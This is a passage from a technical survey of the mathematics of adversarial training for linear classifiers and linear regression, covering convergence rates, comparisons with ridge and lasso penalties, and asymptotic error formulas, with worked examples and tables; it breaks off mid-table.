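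Although an ℓ2 attack does not change the limit, training against one can approach it in far fewer steps. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single input (1, 0), labelled +1, and a badly chosen starting vector (0, k). The best possible margin is 1. Ordinary training never changes the second weight, because the input's second coordinate is zero, and the first weight grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps. Reaching a margin m therefore takes about exp(km/√(1 − m²)) steps. (The paper gives the exponent as k/(1 − m), which is too large.) With k = 10 and a step size of 1, a margin of 0.9 takes nearly a billion steps.

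Adversarial training with ε = 0.9 and the same step size gets there in 13 steps. Each step also subtracts a multiple of εw/‖w‖₂, which directly shrinks the useless second weight. This shrinkage removes boundary tilting in directions where the data do not vary.

For any separable dataset whose largest margin M exceeds ε, Charles and colleagues proved that the adversarial loss falls at least as fast as ln²(t)/t, up to a constant, if the step size is small enough. The number of steps needed to reach a margin of ε is polynomial in 1/(M − ε). In their experiments on two species of iris flower, training quickly reached a margin of ε and then slowed. After that, every attacked score is positive, and further progress is logarithmic again.

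The speed-up depends on taking gradient steps. Charles and colleagues also studied a version that retrains fully in each round, choosing any hyperplane that correctly classifies the original inputs and all the adversarial examples found so far. The number of rounds it needs can grow exponentially with the dimension. The proof assumes that retraining picks the worst such hyperplane every time, whereas a solver that returned the max-margin hyperplane would finish in one round.

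Li and colleagues attribute the speed-up to the length of w. The part of w perpendicular to the max-margin direction stays bounded, so the angle to that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/‖w‖₂. The length grows like ln(t)/M in ordinary training and at least like ln(t)/(M − ε) in adversarial training. An attack budget ε of 95% of M makes w roughly 20 times as long after many steps, and the angle correspondingly smaller, but the rate remains logarithmic. To get a faster rate of about 1/√T after T steps, Li and colleagues choose ε so that M − ε shrinks roughly like 1/√T. This requires knowing M almost exactly before the training that is supposed to find it.

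### ℓ∞ attacks and the step size

For ℓ∞ attacks, the theorem of Li and colleagues covers only step sizes below a limit that contains the factor e^(−ε√d), where d is the number of coordinates. With ε = 0.25 and d = 10,000, this factor is about 10⁻¹¹, which makes the steps far smaller than any used in practice.

Feng and Paudice removed this restriction. If some hyperplane withstands the attack on every training input, gradient descent with any constant step size tends to the robust max-margin direction. After t steps, the distance between that direction and w/‖w‖₂ is at most a constant times

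ln ln t / ln t.

The earlier bound was of order 1/√(ln t), which is larger.

The inputs A and B show that the new rate is tight. Both weights are positive after the first step and stay positive, so the attack always subtracts 1/4 from both coordinates. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training on the shifted inputs (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The shifted A increases only the first weight. The shifted B increases both, but its effect shrinks as the second weight grows. Feng and Paudice calculate that the first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, and their ratio gives the rate.

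The example is unusual because A's second coordinate exactly equals the budget and the second weight never decreases. Soudry and colleagues found a similar rate in ordinary training, but only for degenerate datasets in which some support vector, like the shifted B here, contributes nothing to the max-margin direction. For almost all other datasets, their rate is 1/ln t. The example therefore proves that no better rate holds for every dataset, but not that ln ln t / ln t is typical.

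### A loss that keeps rising

Large step sizes can help ordinary training. Feng and Paudice cite a 2024 theorem by Wu and colleagues showing that the loss may go up and down at first but falls at every step after some transition time. With a step size proportional to the number of steps T, the final loss is about 1/T², compared with 1/T for small steps. More recent results are stronger. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that a constant step size of 1/r reduces the loss to r in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/r). *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that the loss falls exponentially under a simple schedule of increasing step sizes.

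Feng and Paudice proved that ℓ∞ adversarial training has no such general guarantee for constant step sizes. For any budget ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a training set with one input, whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ coordinates all equal 1/(4T²), far below ε. The robust max-margin direction uses only the first coordinate, so training should bring the other weights to zero.

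Gradient descent cannot do this cleanly, because the slope of ε|w_j| is the same however close w_j is to zero. The step therefore doesn't shrink as the weight nears zero, and the weight jumps to the other side. If one weight lands farther from zero, the loss hardly changes, but when 16T⁴ weights do so together, the increase in ε‖w‖₁ can outweigh the gain from the first coordinate and raise the loss. Very small steps keep the jumps small, but then the score has hardly grown by step T.

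For any constant step size, the adversarial loss after T steps is therefore still above a positive number that depends only on ε. If training on this dataset continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often but still tends to zero, because the convergence theorem covers this dataset too. However, no bound on the loss after T steps that shrinks to zero as T grows can hold for all datasets, even when their robust margins are equally large.

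This worst case is extreme. With ε = 1, the theorem requires T to be at least 65, and at T = 65 the input has about 286 million coordinates. For small step sizes, the proof guarantees a loss of only ln(1 + ε/192), or 0.005. That corresponds to an attacked score of about 5.3, so the classifier could already be correct under attack. The failure is more serious with large step sizes, because the attacked input is still misclassified at step T. The theorem does not cover step sizes that shrink over time or methods that can set a weight to exactly zero.

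### The boundary when training stops

The limits describe training that continues forever, and the boundary after a finite number of steps can be far from them. The table shows adversarial training on A and B, starting from zero weights with a step size of 1. The worst-case margin is the ℓ2 margin left after the ℓ∞ attack.

| Boundary | Angle of w from (1, 0) | Worst-case margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
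| Ordinary training, limit | 27° | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Adversarial training, 1,000 steps | 18° | 0.238 | 0.439 |
| Adversarial training, 1 million steps | 12° | 0.245 | 0.457 |
| Adversarial training, 1 billion steps | 9° | 0.247 | 0.466 |
| Adversarial training, limit | 0° | 0.250 | 0.500 |

After a million steps, the second weight should be close to zero but is still a fifth as large as the first. Training has by then achieved about 80% of the possible gain in worst-case margin but only about half of the possible gain in ℓ∞ margin, which is the size of the largest attack the classifier can withstand. With a thousand times as many steps, the gain in ℓ∞ margin rises to about 60% of what is possible.

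The loss is a poor guide to when to stop. In ordinary training it falls like 1/t, while the gap to the largest margin shrinks only like 1/ln t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. The loss on held-out data can even rise while the boundary improves. If the max-margin hyperplane misclassifies a held-out input, the loss on that input increases like ln t as the weights grow. Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, but the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend watching the error rate instead. By the same reasoning, robust error on held-out data is a better guide for adversarial training than the adversarial loss, especially since a larger training margin does not guarantee fewer errors on new data.

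Other algorithms approach the max-margin direction faster in ordinary linear training. Nacson and colleagues enlarged the steps to compensate for the vanishing gradient and proved a rate of ln(t)/√t for the exponential loss. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) list later methods with rates of 1/t and e^(−t), but warn that such large steps may overshoot in nonlinear models.

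They also proved that plain gradient descent is just as slow in a network with two rectified linear units trained on two inputs, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. The best boundary is at 0. For almost every starting point that already classifies both inputs correctly, the boundary's distance from 0 eventually shrinks like C/ln t, where the constant C depends on the starting weights. A poor start can therefore still affect the boundary long after the training error has reached zero.

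## Linear regression: adversarial training compared with norm penalties

Rescaling a linear classifier does not move its decision boundary. Linear regression has no such boundary because it predicts a number y instead of a class. Its prediction is x·β, where β is the weight vector, so shrinking β changes its predictions. Regression is therefore a good test of whether adversarial training does anything that a penalty on large weights does not.

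### The attacked squared error

An attacker with budget ε perturbs x to make the squared error as large as possible. The perturbation can move the prediction by up to ε‖β‖∗ in either direction. The attacker moves it away from y by the full amount, so the absolute error grows by exactly ε‖β‖∗. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average over the n training examples of

(|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖∗)².

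*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and colleagues, 2023) compares this objective with those of established methods that penalise large weights. In the table, e is the error y − x·β on a training example and λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Method | Quantity minimised |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | mean(e²) + λ‖β‖₂² |
| Lasso | mean(e²) + λ‖β‖₁ |
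| Square-root lasso | mean(e²) + 2λ‖β‖₁·√mean(e²) + λ²‖β‖₁² |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | mean(e²) + 2ε‖β‖₂·mean(\|e\|) + ε²‖β‖₂² |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | mean(e²) + 2ε‖β‖₁·mean(\|e\|) + ε²‖β‖₁² |

The square-root lasso is usually written as √mean(e²) + λ‖β‖₁. The table shows the square of that expression, which has the same minimiser.

ℓ2 adversarial training contains the ridge penalty with λ = ε², plus a term that grows with the errors. Under ℓ∞ attacks this extra term is a lasso penalty whose strength, 2ε·mean(|e|), adjusts to how well the model fits. The ℓ∞ objective differs from the square-root lasso only in using the mean absolute error instead of the root mean square error. For Gaussian errors, the mean absolute error is about 80% of the root mean square. In classification the whole attack term can fade, but here ε²‖β‖∗² remains even if the model fits perfectly.

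*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) showed that the two methods differ in how the attacker may divide the perturbation budget among the examples. Suppose the attacker can perturb example i by up to t_i, and only the average of t_i^p is limited, to ε^p. As p goes to infinity, every example gets the same budget ε, which gives adversarial training. At p = 2, the attacker does best by making t_i proportional to the absolute residual |e_i|, and for ℓ∞ perturbations the result is the square-root lasso.

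Work on robust optimisation had already produced a similar result for classifiers. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) showed that training a support vector machine against certain perturbations is equivalent to adding an ordinary norm penalty. These perturbations share one total budget c across all training examples. If the data are not separable, the attacker can always raise the total loss by c‖w‖∗, so the penalty is outside the loss. In adversarial training, each example has its own budget, so the attack term remains inside the loss.

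### An example with one weight

Suppose there is one input coordinate and two training examples, both with x = 1, whose outputs are 1 and 3. Least squares gives β = 2. The table shows how β shrinks as the budget grows, with λ = ε for the square-root lasso.

| ε | β from adversarial training | β from the square-root lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.02 |
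| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Under adversarial training, β equals (2 − ε)/(1 + ε²) until it reaches 1 at ε ≈ 0.62. It then stays at 1, where the model fits the first output exactly, until ε passes 1. In this range, lowering β would increase both errors at rate 1 and reduce the attack term only at rate ε. Once ε passes 1, any reduction in β lowers the loss, and β jumps to zero. Ridge regression gives 2/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero, and the lasso gives 2 − λ/2, which reaches zero gradually.

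Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, in general, β = 0 is optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the training inputs, y is the vector of outputs, and the norm in the numerator is the attacker's. In the example this gives 4/4 = 1. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) found the same collapse in real data in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, where they predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten measurements. Under ℓ2 adversarial training, all ten weights dropped to zero together at a budget of about 0.3, while the ridge weights decayed slowly.

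### Fitting the training data exactly

If d exceeds n and the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors fit every training output exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that when the attack budget is below a threshold, adversarial training yields the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the vector with the smallest ‖β‖∗ among them. This vector has the smallest Euclidean length under ℓ2 attacks and the smallest sum of absolute weights under ℓ∞ attacks, in which case it usually has at most n nonzero weights.

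A single training example with x = 2 and y = 6 shows why the threshold exists. The attacked error is |6 − 2β| + ε|β|, where ε is the attack budget. Between β = 0 and β = 3, raising β by one unit reduces the first term by 2 and increases the second by ε. The solution is therefore β = 3, an exact fit, when ε is below 2, and β = 0 when ε is above 2. Ridge regression gives β = 12/(4 + λ) and the lasso gives β = 3 − λ/8 (or 0 if that is negative), so neither fits the example exactly for any positive λ.

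With several examples, the threshold depends on how strongly each output affects the norm of the interpolator. Let a_i be the rate at which the smallest possible ‖β‖∗ changes with output i. If the model misses that output by a small amount t, the error term raises the objective by 2ε‖β‖∗t/n. The smaller norm lowers it by at most 2ε²‖β‖∗|a_i|t. An exact fit is therefore optimal as long as

ε ≤ 1/(n·max|a_i|).

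Ridge regression and the lasso have no such threshold, because missing a training response by a small amount t adds only t²/n to their objective. They reach the minimum-norm interpolator only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

In simulations with 60 examples and 200 Gaussian features, training error fell abruptly to practically zero at the predicted budget with adversarial training, but approached zero gradually with ridge and lasso. Stefansson and colleagues proved that the square-root lasso also fits the training data exactly when its regularization parameter is below a threshold, which is usually higher than the one for adversarial training.

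Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold usually rose with the number of features, and suggested that interpolators with a higher threshold should be more robust. Their bound supports this only indirectly. It limits the difference between the square roots of the standard risk, which is the expected squared error on new inputs, and the adversarial risk, which is the same error after the worst perturbation. Since an interpolator has no training error, the bound simplifies to the test budget times ‖β‖∗. The threshold cancels out, so the bound guarantees more robustness only if the norm of the weights falls.

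### When adversarial training matches ridge or lasso

With fewer weights than examples, adversarial training can give exactly the same solutions as ridge or lasso. Ribeiro and colleagues proved this for positive outputs and inputs centred at zero, if the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its output. Every error is then positive, and because the inputs average to zero, the mean absolute error equals the average output whatever the weights are. The attack then acts as a penalty that depends only on ‖β‖∗, and ridge (for ℓ2 attacks) or lasso (for ℓ∞ attacks) gives the same solution for some λ.

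These conditions are restrictive because they rule out a constant term that would absorb the average output. But an approximate match holds more widely. If the inputs and noise are Gaussian and data are unlimited, the mean absolute error is a fixed fraction of the root mean square error. The adversarial objective then depends only on the mean squared error and ‖β‖∗, and it increases with both. Its minimiser therefore has the smallest squared error for its norm, as ridge and lasso solutions do. On the diabetes data, ℓ∞ adversarial training and lasso gave almost indistinguishable weights at the same ‖β‖₁.

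The match with ridge also holds during training. Sabelli analysed stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks with Gaussian inputs. Up to constant factors, the risk evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a step size that both change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge problem. However, no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the most robust weights, even when the outputs have no noise.

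### A budget that does not depend on the noise

The right lasso penalty depends on how noisy the outputs are, which is usually unknown. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, the lasso-like penalty is 2ε‖β‖₁·mean(|e|), so it adjusts automatically to the size of the errors. If the outputs in the one-weight example were 0 and 4 instead of 1 and 3, the mean absolute error at β = 2 would double, and so would the penalty at the same budget.

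Ribeiro and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for outputs generated as x·β₀ plus noise. Let z be the vector of noise values in the training set. If ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀz‖∞/‖z‖₁, the mean squared difference between the fitted and true values of x·β₀ on the training inputs is at most

8ε‖β₀‖₁(mean(|z|) + 10ε‖β₀‖₁).

Doubling the noise doesn't change the required budget, because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the condition. For Gaussian noise, the budget is proportional to M√(ln d / n), where M is the largest absolute value in X. The lasso has an error bound of the same order, but only if its penalty is scaled to the noise. The guarantee for adversarial training is weaker when there is almost no noise, because the term 80ε²‖β₀‖₁² remains in the bound.

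Stefansson and colleagues extended the result to all p from 2 to infinity. They also showed that the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n if few of the true weights are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the approach to kernel regression, which can fit nonlinear functions.

In a test on wheat genomes with 252 training lines, Ribeiro and colleagues set the adversarial budget by replacing the unknown noise with random Gaussian numbers. Adversarial training then predicted about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation. This budget is chosen for accuracy and may differ from the strength of a real attack. For large n, it also exceeds the threshold for exact fitting, so the guarantee does not cover minimum-norm interpolators. On the same data, with 1,000 genetic markers, tuned lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training predicted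 much better than the interpolator with the smallest ‖β‖₁. With up to 16,000 markers, all three performed similarly.

### What happens when features are added

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the effect of dimension to two quantities. They proved that the adversarial risk is always between one and two times

standard risk + ε²‖β‖∗².

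If the standard risk is small, a model becomes arbitrarily vulnerable as d grows exactly when ε‖β‖∗ grows without limit.

In one of their examples, y has variance 1 and each of d features equals y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d. Weights of 1/√d on every feature predict y with a standard risk of 1/d. The weight vector has an ℓ2 norm of 1 but an ℓ1 norm of √d. With an attack budget of ε = 0.01, going from 100 to 10,000 features lowers the standard risk from 0.01 to 0.0001 but raises the ℓ∞ adversarial risk from 0.036 to 1.02. Under an ℓ2 attack with the same budget, the adversarial risk falls from 0.012 to 0.0004.

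The rise under ℓ∞ attacks comes from the scaling of the inputs. Each feature has a correlation of 0.71 with y in any dimension, but its values shrink like 1/√d while the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. If we rescale the features to constant variance, the budget grows in proportion to √d. Ribeiro and Schön call this a mismatch and argue that it appears in influential examples, including one by Tsipras and colleagues. The criticism does not fit that last example, where the features have a variance of 1 in any dimension and the budget can shrink like 1/√d.

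Ribeiro and Schön then studied the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, for independent features of equal variance and a true weight vector of fixed length r. If the noise has variance σ² and the features have variance 1, then for large d and n

‖β‖₂² ≈ r²·n/d + σ²/(d/n − 1).

The weight vector therefore gets shorter as features are added, which makes the model more robust to ℓ2 attacks. The sum of absolute weights does not shrink. It stayed near 0.8r√n in simulations without noise, and this result is stated as a conjecture. The factor 0.8 is close to √(2/π), the value expected for a weight vector pointing in a random direction. The table shows how both norms change with d when n is fixed.

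| What stays constant as d grows | ‖β‖₂ | ‖β‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each feature | falls like 1/√d | constant |
| Typical size of the largest coordinate | falls like √(ln d / d) | grows like √(ln d) |
| Typical Euclidean length of the input | constant | grows like √d |

Adding features can also improve accuracy while harming robustness. In another simulation, the features were noisy measurements of 20 hidden variables that determined the output, and the inputs kept a constant Euclidean length. Adding features steadily lowered both the standard risk and the ℓ2 adversarial risk, but the ℓ∞ adversarial risk grew in proportion to d.

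Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training prevented this growth. Ridge regression did not, and ℓ2 adversarial training did so only at budgets large enough to set all weights to zero. With a fixed training budget, ℓ∞ adversarial training also sets all weights to zero once d is large enough, because the individual coordinates shrink as d grows, and so does the budget at which β = 0 becomes optimal. The resulting model is robust only because it predicts zero for every input.

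### The trade-off curve

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) determined how much accuracy a regression model must give up for robustness when data are unlimited, assuming ℓ2 attacks and independent Gaussian features of variance 1. They traced the Pareto curve, the set of pairs of standard and adversarial risk where neither can fall without raising the other.

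Every point on the curve comes from multiplying the true weight vector by some factor c between 0 and 1. Turning the vector would only add error, because all directions have the same variance. In their main example, the signal and the noise each contribute 1 to the variance of the output, after division by d. The standard risk is then

R = 1 + (1 − c)²,

and the adversarial risk is R + ε²c² + 2√(2/π)·εc√R. The table uses their test budget of 0.5. This is short compared with a typical input, which has length 32 when d = 1,000, but it shifts the prediction of the true model by half a standard deviation of the signal.

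| c | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The curve runs from c = 1 to c = 0.52, and shrinking the weights further raises both risks. At c = 0.8, the standard risk has risen by only 4%, but the adversarial risk has fallen by two thirds of the possible amount. Regression has this trade-off because shrinking the weights makes every prediction too small. There was no such trade-off under ℓ2 attacks for two Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction.

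### How the amount of data changes the result

With a finite training set, adversarial training also reduces errors in estimating the weights. Javanmard and colleagues let n and d grow together at a fixed sample ratio α = n/d and derived the exact limits of both risks. Their predictions closely matched simulations with 1,000 features. As α increases, the achievable risks of adversarial training approach the Pareto curve if the training budget is chosen to suit the desired balance between the two risks. This budget need not equal the test budget.

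When data are scarce (α below 1), small and moderate training budgets lower the standard risk. The benefit is largest near α = 1, where ordinary least squares has a large estimation error that shrinkage can reduce. For α above 1, the standard risk of ordinary least squares in the example is α/(α − 1), which is 11 at α = 1.1, 2 at α = 2 and 1.11 at α = 10. Noise alone accounts for 1, so little estimation error is left to remove at α = 10. With that much data, adversarial training hardly changes the standard risk at small budgets and raises it quickly at larger ones.

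The standard risk of least squares also peaks at d = n, where the model first fits the training data exactly, and falls again as more features are added, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues found that adversarial training keeps this peak but larger budgets move it to higher values of d/n. This agrees with the threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues. For such features, the threshold rises with d/n, so with a larger budget, more features are needed before training fits the data exactly.

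### Other norms and unequal variances

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extended the analysis of unlimited data to any attack norm and any covariance matrix Σ. They proved that, up to a constant factor, the lowest possible adversarial risk is achieved by the weights that minimise

(β − β₀)ᵀΣ(β − β₀) + ε²‖β‖∗²,

where β₀ is the true weight vector. For ℓ2 attacks the solution is the ridge formula (Σ + ε²I)⁻¹Σβ₀. In the example of Javanmard and colleagues, it gives c = 0.8 instead of 0.52, and its adversarial risk of 1.85 is only 5% above the minimum.

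Whether the true model is robust depends on how its weights are spread. Dohmatob and Scetbon let the variance along the k-th eigenvector of Σ fall like a power of k, and the squared true weight along it fall like k^(−s). The squared length of the true weight vector β₀ is then the sum of k^(−s), which stays bounded as d grows if s > 1 and diverges otherwise. This produces a phase transition at s = 1. If s > 1, the true model is close to the most robust one under small ℓ2 attacks. If s ≤ 1, the true model and any model close enough to it are far from robust, although robust models exist.

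Suppose that d = 10,000, the variances are 1/k², every true weight is 1 and the outputs have no noise. The true model has no standard risk, but its weight vector has length 100, so an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.01 gives it an adversarial risk of 1. The ridge formula nearly removes the weights on directions where the inputs hardly vary. There is still a trade-off, but the adversarial risk falls to about 0.028 while the standard risk rises only to about 0.008, which is half a percent of the output's variance.

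Under ℓ∞ attacks, the true model can fail even when all features have the same variance. Dohmatob and Scetbon gave the example of true weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their squares have a bounded sum, but their absolute values add up to about ln d for d features. With an attack budget of 1/ln d, the true model's adversarial risk therefore does not tend to zero as d grows, while the lowest achievable adversarial risk does if the noise also tends to zero. The gap grows slowly with d, since ln d is only 9.2 for 10,000 features.

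## Dimension and sample size growing in proportion

The proportional limit that Javanmard and colleagues used for regression also gives exact results for classification with a limited amount of data. A problem with 4,000 examples and 1,000 coordinates has almost the same errors as one with 4 million examples and a million coordinates, because both have a sample ratio α of 4.

### From d weights to a few numbers

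The simplest case is a weight vector computed by averaging yx over the training set, which estimates the nearest-centroid direction. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ, where ‖μ‖₂ = 1, and variance 1 in every direction. The average then equals μ plus noise with variance 1/n in each of the d coordinates. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d small random terms that average 1/n each, so for large d it is very close to d/n = 1/α. The noise is also nearly perpendicular to μ, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and μ is close to 1/√(1 + 1/α), or 0.89 at α = 4. The weights differ from one training set to the next, but the angle hardly changes, so the standard error at α = 4 stays at about 18.6%, compared with 15.9% for unlimited data.

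Adversarial training has no explicit formula for w, but for Gaussian inputs its errors also depend on only three numbers. These are the alignment of w with the true vector, the length of w (measured by how much the score w·x varies across inputs), and the norm ‖w‖∗, which determines how far an attack with a given budget can shift the score. As d grows, each number converges to a value that depends on α, the budget and the data model, but not on the particular training examples.

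Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis found these values in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification* (2023) using a comparison theorem for Gaussian random matrices. Training on random data is an optimisation problem that contains an n-by-d random matrix. The theorem gives a simpler problem that has the same limit but contains two random vectors instead of the matrix. One can then fix the few numbers that matter and optimise over everything else by hand. For ℓ∞ attacks, this leaves a problem with eight unknown numbers, however large d is.

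Tanner and colleagues instead derived their eight equations by following an iterative algorithm that solves the training problem and whose progress depends only on a few averages. Four of the equations contain the loss, the training budget and α, and the other four contain the variances of the inputs, the true weights and the directions that training defends. The theory is exact only in the limit, but it matched Taheri and colleagues' simulations with 200 coordinates and Tanner and colleagues' simulations with 1,000.

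### Alignment, standard error and boundary error

Tanner and colleagues draw all inputs from a single Gaussian distribution centred at zero. The label is the sign of w₀·x, possibly after adding noise, where w₀ is the true weight vector. There is no gap between the classes, so many inputs lie close to the true boundary.

Without label noise, a learned vector w makes a mistake when w·x and w₀·x have opposite signs. If the inputs have equal variance in every direction, we can picture this in the plane that contains w and w₀. The two boundaries are lines that cross at the same angle as the vectors, and the classifiers disagree in the two wedges between the lines. The standard error is therefore

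(1/π) arccos(c),

where c is the cosine of the angle between w and w₀. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees and a standard error of 14.4%. For a general covariance matrix Σ, the formula still holds if c is the correlation between the two scores, w₀ᵀΣw / √(w₀ᵀΣw₀ · wᵀΣw). Label noise lowers c by a constant factor, so even w = w₀ then makes some mistakes.

The boundary error also depends on K = ε‖w‖∗/√(wᵀΣw), the number of standard deviations by which the attack shifts the score. The attack flips every correct prediction whose score is less than K standard deviations from zero. The table shows the errors for K = 0.2 and no label noise.

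| Cosine c | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 41.6% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 9.2% | 23.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

In every row, 15.9% of all inputs lie within reach of the boundary. A poorly aligned classifier misclassifies many of them even without an attack, which counts as standard error. As alignment improves, the classifier labels more of them correctly before the attack, so they count towards boundary error instead.

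Tanner and colleagues describe this as a competition between the two errors. The table shows that robust error falls with better alignment when K is fixed, so the two errors conflict only if turning w towards w₀ also increases K. This cannot happen under an ℓ2 attack when all directions have the same variance, because ‖w‖₂ is then a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of the score.

### Budget, sample ratio and norm

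In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi applied this kind of analysis to two Gaussian classes. Much depends on whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some hyperplane classifies every training input correctly even under attack. They proved that this changes abruptly at a critical sample ratio. Below it, the data are robustly separable with a probability that tends to 1, and above it with a probability that tends to 0. For ℓ2 attacks on classes with variance 1 in every direction, the critical ratio is the reciprocal of the smallest value, over all numbers θ, of

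E[ max(0, (ε + g)√(1 + θ²) − θ‖μ‖₂)² ],

where g is a standard Gaussian variable. For ‖μ‖₂ = 1 this gives about 3.7 examples per dimension without an attack and 1.5 with ε = 0.5.

Below the critical ratio, gradient descent tends to the robust max-margin direction. For ℓ2 attacks this direction does not depend on the budget, so ℓ2 training has no effect on standard accuracy. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training reduce standard accuracy in this regime. Above the critical ratio, they found that larger ℓ2 budgets raised standard accuracy at every sample ratio they tried. Larger ℓ∞ budgets first raised it and then lowered it, and the turning point depended on α. A larger budget also lowers the critical ratio, so increasing the budget can move a training set from below the critical ratio to above it. Standard accuracy under ℓ∞ training can then fall, rise and fall again as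 the budget grows.

At large budgets w is short, so the logistic loss is nearly linear and training mainly increases the average attacked score, v·w − ε‖w‖∗, where v is the average of yx over the training set. Under an ℓ2 attack, w becomes zero once ε reaches ‖v‖₂, and just below that budget w points along v. The classifier is then the estimated nearest-centroid rule, which works well for classes with equal variances. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the last nonzero weight is on the largest coordinate of v. Just below the budget where that weight reaches zero, the classifier uses a single coordinate and discards almost all the available information.

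Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plotted results for test attacks as strong as the training attacks. Robust accuracy mostly fell as both attacks grew stronger, but that doesn't show that adversarial training was harmful, since the test also became harder.

Taheri and colleagues varied the training and test budgets separately, mainly for ℓ∞ attacks. The training budget that gave the lowest robust error was usually larger than the test budget, and it increased as α fell. They saw the same pattern on MNIST digits. A possible explanation comes from the formulas for ℓ2 attacks on classes with equal variances, where robust error depends on w only through its angle with μ. The best training budget is then the one that gives the most accurate estimate of the direction of μ, and it is the same for every test budget. In this case, adversarial training helps only by reducing estimation error, and more of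 it is needed when data are scarce.

The effect on standard error also depended on the amount of data. The training budget made hardly any difference at very small sample ratios. Adversarial training lowered standard error at intermediate ratios and raised it at large ones. Both errors fell steadily as α increased, with a second sharp drop just past the critical ratio. Neither group found the peak that least-squares regression risk has at d = n.

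As α grew, robust error approached that of the robust Bayes rule, the best possible classifier under attack. Taheri and colleagues proved that for ℓ2 attacks this happens with any training budget from zero up to the length of the class mean. A budget of zero is ordinary training, so with enough data, adversarial training brings no benefit over it against these attacks.

### The Block Feature Model

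Such results seem to make adversarial training pointless when data are plentiful, but they come from models in which all features are alike. Tanner and colleagues therefore introduced the Block Feature Model, which divides the coordinates into blocks. Four numbers describe each block:

- ψ, the variance of its inputs;
- t, the average squared true weight;
- Υ, the strength with which the attacker can perturb the block;
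- Δ, the strength of the attack that training assumes, which determines how strongly training defends the block.

Up to a common scale factor, the test attack lowers the score by ε√(Σ_j Υ_j w_j²). The training attack lowers it by the same expression, with Δ_j in place of Υ_j and its own budget in place of ε.

A block's usefulness depends on ψt, the variance it contributes to the true score, while its robustness also depends on how that product is split between ψ and t. Tanner and colleagues compared low-variance features (ψ = 0.5, t = 2) with high-variance features (ψ = 2, t = 0.5). Both kinds are equally useful because ψt = 1, but the low-variance features need larger weights, so the same attack shifts the true score twice as far. With ε = 0.2 and plentiful data, the formulas give a robust error of about 22% for a classifier with only the low-variance features and 11% for one with only the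 high-variance features. Both classifiers have a standard error of 1.6%, which comes from a little label noise.

### One kind of feature

Tanner and colleagues proved that with a single block, adversarial training changes standard and robust error by at most a constant divided by α. A training budget can help or hurt when data are scarce, but at α = 1,000 it makes almost no difference. (The budget must not be so large that training sets w to zero.)

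Their equations for large α show the reason. If the ordinary weight penalty is negligible, training multiplies the true weight on each coordinate by a number proportional to

1 / (1 + sΔ/ψ),

where s is zero for ordinary training and positive for adversarial training. With one block, Δ/ψ is the same for every coordinate, so all weights shrink by the same factor and the boundary stays where it is.

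### Two blocks and the choice of what to defend

With two blocks, the factors can differ and the boundary can turn. For example, two equally large blocks might have true weights of the same typical size but variances of 5 and 0.2, the values Tanner and colleagues used in one experiment. The low-variance block is the non-robust one. If training defends both blocks equally, Δ/ψ is 0.2 for the robust block and 5 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust weights shrink much more.

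The table gives the errors in this example for unlimited data, no label noise and a uniform ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.2. The first column shows the ratio of the size of the non-robust weights to that of the robust ones, as a fraction of the true ratio.

| Non-robust weight kept | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
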